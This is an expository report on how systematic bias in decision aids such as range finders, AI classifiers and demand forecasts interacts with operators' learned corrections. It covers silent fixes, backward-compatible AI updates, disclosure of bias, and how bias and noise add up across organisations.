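A designer who knows that a range finder reads 8 metres too long can subtract 8 metres inside the instrument, so that operators don't have to. This is usually the best choice, because it corrects the whole bias once, whereas operators tend to correct only part of it, even after learning its direction and size. But some biases are kept for good reasons, and removing one can cause new errors if operators have already adapted to it.

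### Biases that remain

The designer may not know about the bias when the aid goes into use. If operators discover it first and correct for it without reporting it, the designer may never find out, because the operators' final answers are right. A designer who logs the aid's readings as well as those answers would see a steady gap of 8 metres between them and could investigate.

The bias may also differ between sites. Suppose a range finder reads 4 metres long at one site and 12 at another, with noise of 6 metres at both. The squared errors are 52 and 180. If the designer subtracts the average bias of 8 everywhere, both become 52. This helps the second site but not the first, where readings are now 4 metres short instead of 4 metres long. After three cases, a correction learned at each site from its own feedback would do better than subtracting the average.

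Some biases are deliberate safety margins. Suppose an aid estimates a vehicle's stopping distance with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 6 metres, and the loss is 1 unit per metre of overestimate and 9 units per metre of underestimate. The designer minimises the expected loss by adding 7.7 metres to every estimate. If the margin is rounded up to 8 metres, the expected loss is 10.5 units. An operator who notices that the estimates run long and subtracts 8 metres reduces the mean squared error from 100 to 36 but raises the expected loss to 23.9 units. An operator who doesn't know about the margin and adds another 8 metres for safety raises the expected loss to about 16 units.

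Operators therefore need to know whether a bias is a fault or a deliberate margin. A display could show the best estimate and the margin separately, so that operators don't have to infer the margin from errors. An experiment would have to test whether operators then keep the margin instead of correcting for it.

### An unannounced fix

Suppose the designer finds an unintended bias of 8 metres and removes it in a software update without telling anyone. An operator who has learned to subtract 8 metres from the display's reading keeps doing so. Before the update, the operator's error was only the noise, with a mean squared error of 36. After the update, the operator's error is −8 plus the same noise, so the mean squared error rises to 64 + 36 = 100, the same as if the operator had used the old display's readings without correcting them.

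Whether the fix helps depends on how much of the bias an operator had been correcting. Participants in the art gallery task corrected overestimates by 5 metres out of 8 and underestimates by 2.5 metres. The table includes operators who correct by about the same proportions.

| Metres the operator subtracts | Squared error before the fix | Squared error after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 36 |
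| 2.5 | 66 | 42 |
| 4 | 52 | 52 |
| 5 | 45 | 61 |
| 8 | 36 | 100 |

Removing the bias helps operators who had been correcting for less than half of it and harms those who had been correcting for more, so the most skilled operators lose the most. Operators who had given the display less weight without correcting for its bias also benefit. For example, if an operator gives the display half the weight and their own estimates have a standard deviation of 10 metres, their squared error falls from 50 to 34 square metres.

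Relearning can be slow even with feedback on every case. An operator who averages all past errors and has seen 100 cases before the update will still subtract 6.7 metres after 20 cases with the new version, which gives a squared error of about 81. The correction falls to 4 metres only after another 80 cases. An operator who averages only the last ten errors recovers after ten cases. A message that the offset is gone would let both operators recover immediately, provided they read and believe it.

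### Updates that move an AI system's errors

Experiments on AI updates show a similar loss, although the errors depend on the type of case rather than being a constant offset. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses an AI that predicts with 95 per cent accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she knows she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 per cent accurate but errs on elderly patients, and by following it she makes mistakes that she would not have made before.

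One experiment used an assembly-line game in which workers could accept or override the judgements of an AI called Marvin. Workers judged 150 objects. After the 75th, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. In one group, the errors that remained after the update were a subset of the old ones. For example, Marvin might have erred on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares after it. In another group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly.

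The update improved the team's performance when it introduced no new errors. When it did introduce them, workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn the error pattern. In the game, a worker who knew exactly when the old Marvin erred would earn 3.2 cents per object. This would drop to 0.2 cents if the new errors all fell on other objects and the worker kept to the old rule. A worker who accepted every judgement would earn 1 cent.

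Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training sets improved performance every time, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Ordinary training pays no attention to which cases the old version got right. They therefore add a penalty:

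new loss = *L* + *λD*

Here *L* is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and *D* is the same penalty counted only on cases that the old version got right. Raising *λ* increases the penalty for new errors. In their simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss in performance, but high compatibility reduced performance noticeably.

This measure does not work for a constant numerical bias. If a range finder always reads 10 metres long, none of its readings are correct, so an update cannot make a correct reading wrong and will always pass the test. But an operator who subtracts 10 metres from each reading would get every distance wrong once the bias was removed. A developer would have to apply the test to the operator's corrected answers instead of the raw readings.

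The paper also considers a penalty that pushes the new version to imitate the old one, and calls it unfortunate that this copies old mistakes too. But operators who have learned to correct for a constant bias need the new version to keep that bias, or their correction will no longer be valid. A designer who can't reach those operators might therefore keep the bias for a while and remove it later with an announcement. Meanwhile, new operators who haven't learned to correct for it will keep making errors of 8 metres.

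### Telling operators about the bias

If the bias stays, the designer can tell operators about it. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) tested disclosure in a military task where many of the aids' failures were systematic. Sixty teams, each with one person and two software agents, detected and responded to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. Knowledge of the agents' reliability significantly affected team performance and how often operators corrected bad recommendations. Experienced operators also accepted fewer bad recommendations than inexperienced ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that even a minimal basis for judging when to trust an agent helps.

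Performance and corrections measure behaviour, so the benefit is primarily to reliance, although the study treats both measures as signs of trust. Daronnat and colleagues also cite the study for the claim that too much information about an agent's errors can quickly overload users. Its abstract reports no such effect, so the claim needs better support before designers act on it. Overload should be a smaller problem with a constant bias than with errors that depend on several features of a case, because the operator needs only one fact, such as "reads 8 metres long", to make the correction.

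In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate disclosure. Forty-eight Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole based on profiles from real criminal records. The researchers had altered the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased for or against an ethnic group and which features contributed to the bias.

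For each participant, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between cases involving black and white candidates, and between those involving men and women, ignoring its direction. The gaps were smallest with the chart, and the researchers concluded that the explanations made decisions fairer. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance alone produces larger gaps, on average, when there are fewer decisions. The table's chance row gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time.

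| Measure | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Chance alone would produce accuracy gaps at least as large as those observed and would make them shrink in the same way. The gaps are therefore not evidence that the chart reduced bias. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The share of correct decisions among refusals of parole rose from 45 per cent when participants decided alone to 63 per cent with the chart, but this average may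 also depend on the number of decisions. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who is right more than half the time overall should be right in more than half of their refusals. An average of 45 per cent when overall accuracy was 60 per cent suggests a problem with participants who very rarely refused parole.

The AI in the study also had no real bias for participants to correct. The researchers made its recommendations right half the time for every group and generated the charts from random numbers, so adjusting for the displayed bias could not have helped. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (57 per cent) as without it (59 per cent). They found the system harder to use with the chart, though this may be partly because they had to make twice as many decisions. A fair test of disclosure would use an AI with a real bias, give each condition the same number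 of cases, and measure whether people's decisions move in the right direction by the right amount.

### One operator and a whole system

An operator who wants each answer to be close to the truth has no reason to prefer uncorrected noise to an equally costly bias. An organisation that adds up the answers does. The squared error of an average over *N* cases is

*b*² + σ²/*N*

Averaging over more cases reduces random error but not bias. Suppose 100 clinics order a drug each week using an aid that forecasts demand. If every forecast is 10 doses too high, the clinics together order 1,000 doses too many. If the forecasts are right on average but have independent random errors of about 10 doses each, the total is typically off by only about 100.

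This advantage of noise depends on the clinics' errors being independent. Clinics that use the same AI model with similar data may all receive forecasts that are too high in the same week. Each clinic still can't predict its error, but the shared errors don't fully cancel in the organisation's total. With a correlation of only 0.2 between clinics' errors, the total is typically off by about 460 doses instead of 100.

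Noise also cancels only if the organisation can offset one error against another. Clinics that share stock can send spare doses to those that run short, but if clinics don't share, a surplus in one town doesn't help a patient in another. Errors in diagnoses and parole decisions can't be offset either, because an error in one person's favour doesn't compensate someone else for an error against them.

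Clinics may also correct the bias only partly. If each clinic learns to take 7 of the 10 extra doses off its order, its staff have little reason to refine the correction, because the remaining 3 are hard to notice among ordinary weekly variation. But the organisation still buys 300 doses too many every week. It should therefore monitor the average error across sites, which would reveal a bias too small for any one site to detect.

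### A simulation of biased and noisy advice

Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulate the effects of bias and noise across a population. Four decision-makers, pictured as police officers on patrol, move at random among 1,000 people, of whom 90 per cent are guilty of something. On meeting someone, an officer starts with a belief *z* between 0 (certainly innocent) and 1 (certainly guilty), and advice changes it to

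*z*\* = *z*^*β* + *ε*

The officer detains the person if *z*\* is at least 0.5. The bias of the advice is *β*, where 1 is neutral, lower values favour detention and higher values favour release. The noise, *ε*, is zero for an algorithm's advice, but for a human adviser's it can move the result by up to 0.25 or 0.5 in either direction. The simulation therefore compares a biased algorithm with an equally biased human adviser who is also noisy, and the two don't have equal total error.

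Noise reduced the effect of the bias on the number of people detained. In a calculation with initial beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, noiseless advice with a *β* of 0.25 leads officers to detain 94 per cent of the people they meet, compared with 50 per cent under neutral advice. Adding noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 lowers the 94 per cent to 80, because the noise sometimes pushes a belief back below the threshold. With a *β* of 2, which favours release, the same noise raises detentions from 29 to 33 per cent.

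Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied conclude that noise can mitigate the harm of a strong bias by making decision-makers fall back on their prior beliefs. This describes total detentions better than individual decisions. An officer with a belief of 0.3, who thinks a person is probably innocent, never detains that person on neutral, noiseless advice but does so 30 per cent of the time once noise is added. When the officers started out hesitant or aggressive, noise moved the totals away from the officers' own beliefs and towards the totals of an undecided population. Since those beliefs are unrelated to guilt in the model, noise that lowers detentions does so in equal proportion for the guilty and the innocent.

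The totals varied no more from run to run with noisy advice than with noiseless advice, because noise in individual decisions cancelled out over many encounters. The remaining variation came from who happened to meet whom. A bias in the advice, however, shifted the totals in every run. This matches the clinics' total orders. An organisation could therefore have stable yearly figures while its officers treated similar people quite differently.

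For this report, the model's main limitation is that its simulated officers never learn. The model checks whether each decision was right, but the officers don't use the result, so they cannot detect a constant bias and correct for it. The model therefore leaves out the main advantage a constant bias could have over noise. It also assumes that an algorithm's advice is free of noise, which the paper describes as debatable for modern AI systems. The results are predictions from assumed rules, with no human participants. They give designers no reason to add noise to a biased aid when they could remove the bias.

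### Training and measurement when the bias may change

Training operators to check the aid's offset against known distances would prepare them for later versions of the aid, whereas teaching them to "subtract 8" prepares them for only one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6 metres, the average of four checks has a standard error of 3 metres, so operators would usually notice if an 8-metre bias disappeared. Detecting a change of only 2 metres would take far more checks, about 36 for a standard error of 1 metre. An organisation could schedule a few checks after every update, when operators most need feedback. This suggestion extrapolates from Bansal and colleagues' game, where workers received feedback on every object and still lost money while they relearned.

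An update also complicates the measurement of trust. An operator who still subtracts 8 after a silent fix will get answers that are too low and may blame the aid, so their trust could drop just as the aid becomes more accurate. A researcher who counts how often operators override the aid, much as the threat-assessment study counted corrected recommendations, would record this operator as distrustful. A series of answers would show whether the operator is still subtracting 8 or has started to give the aid's answers less weight. Telling the operator about the fix can end the outdated correction, but an operator who has started to give the aid less weight will probably need to see it perform well before using it fully again.
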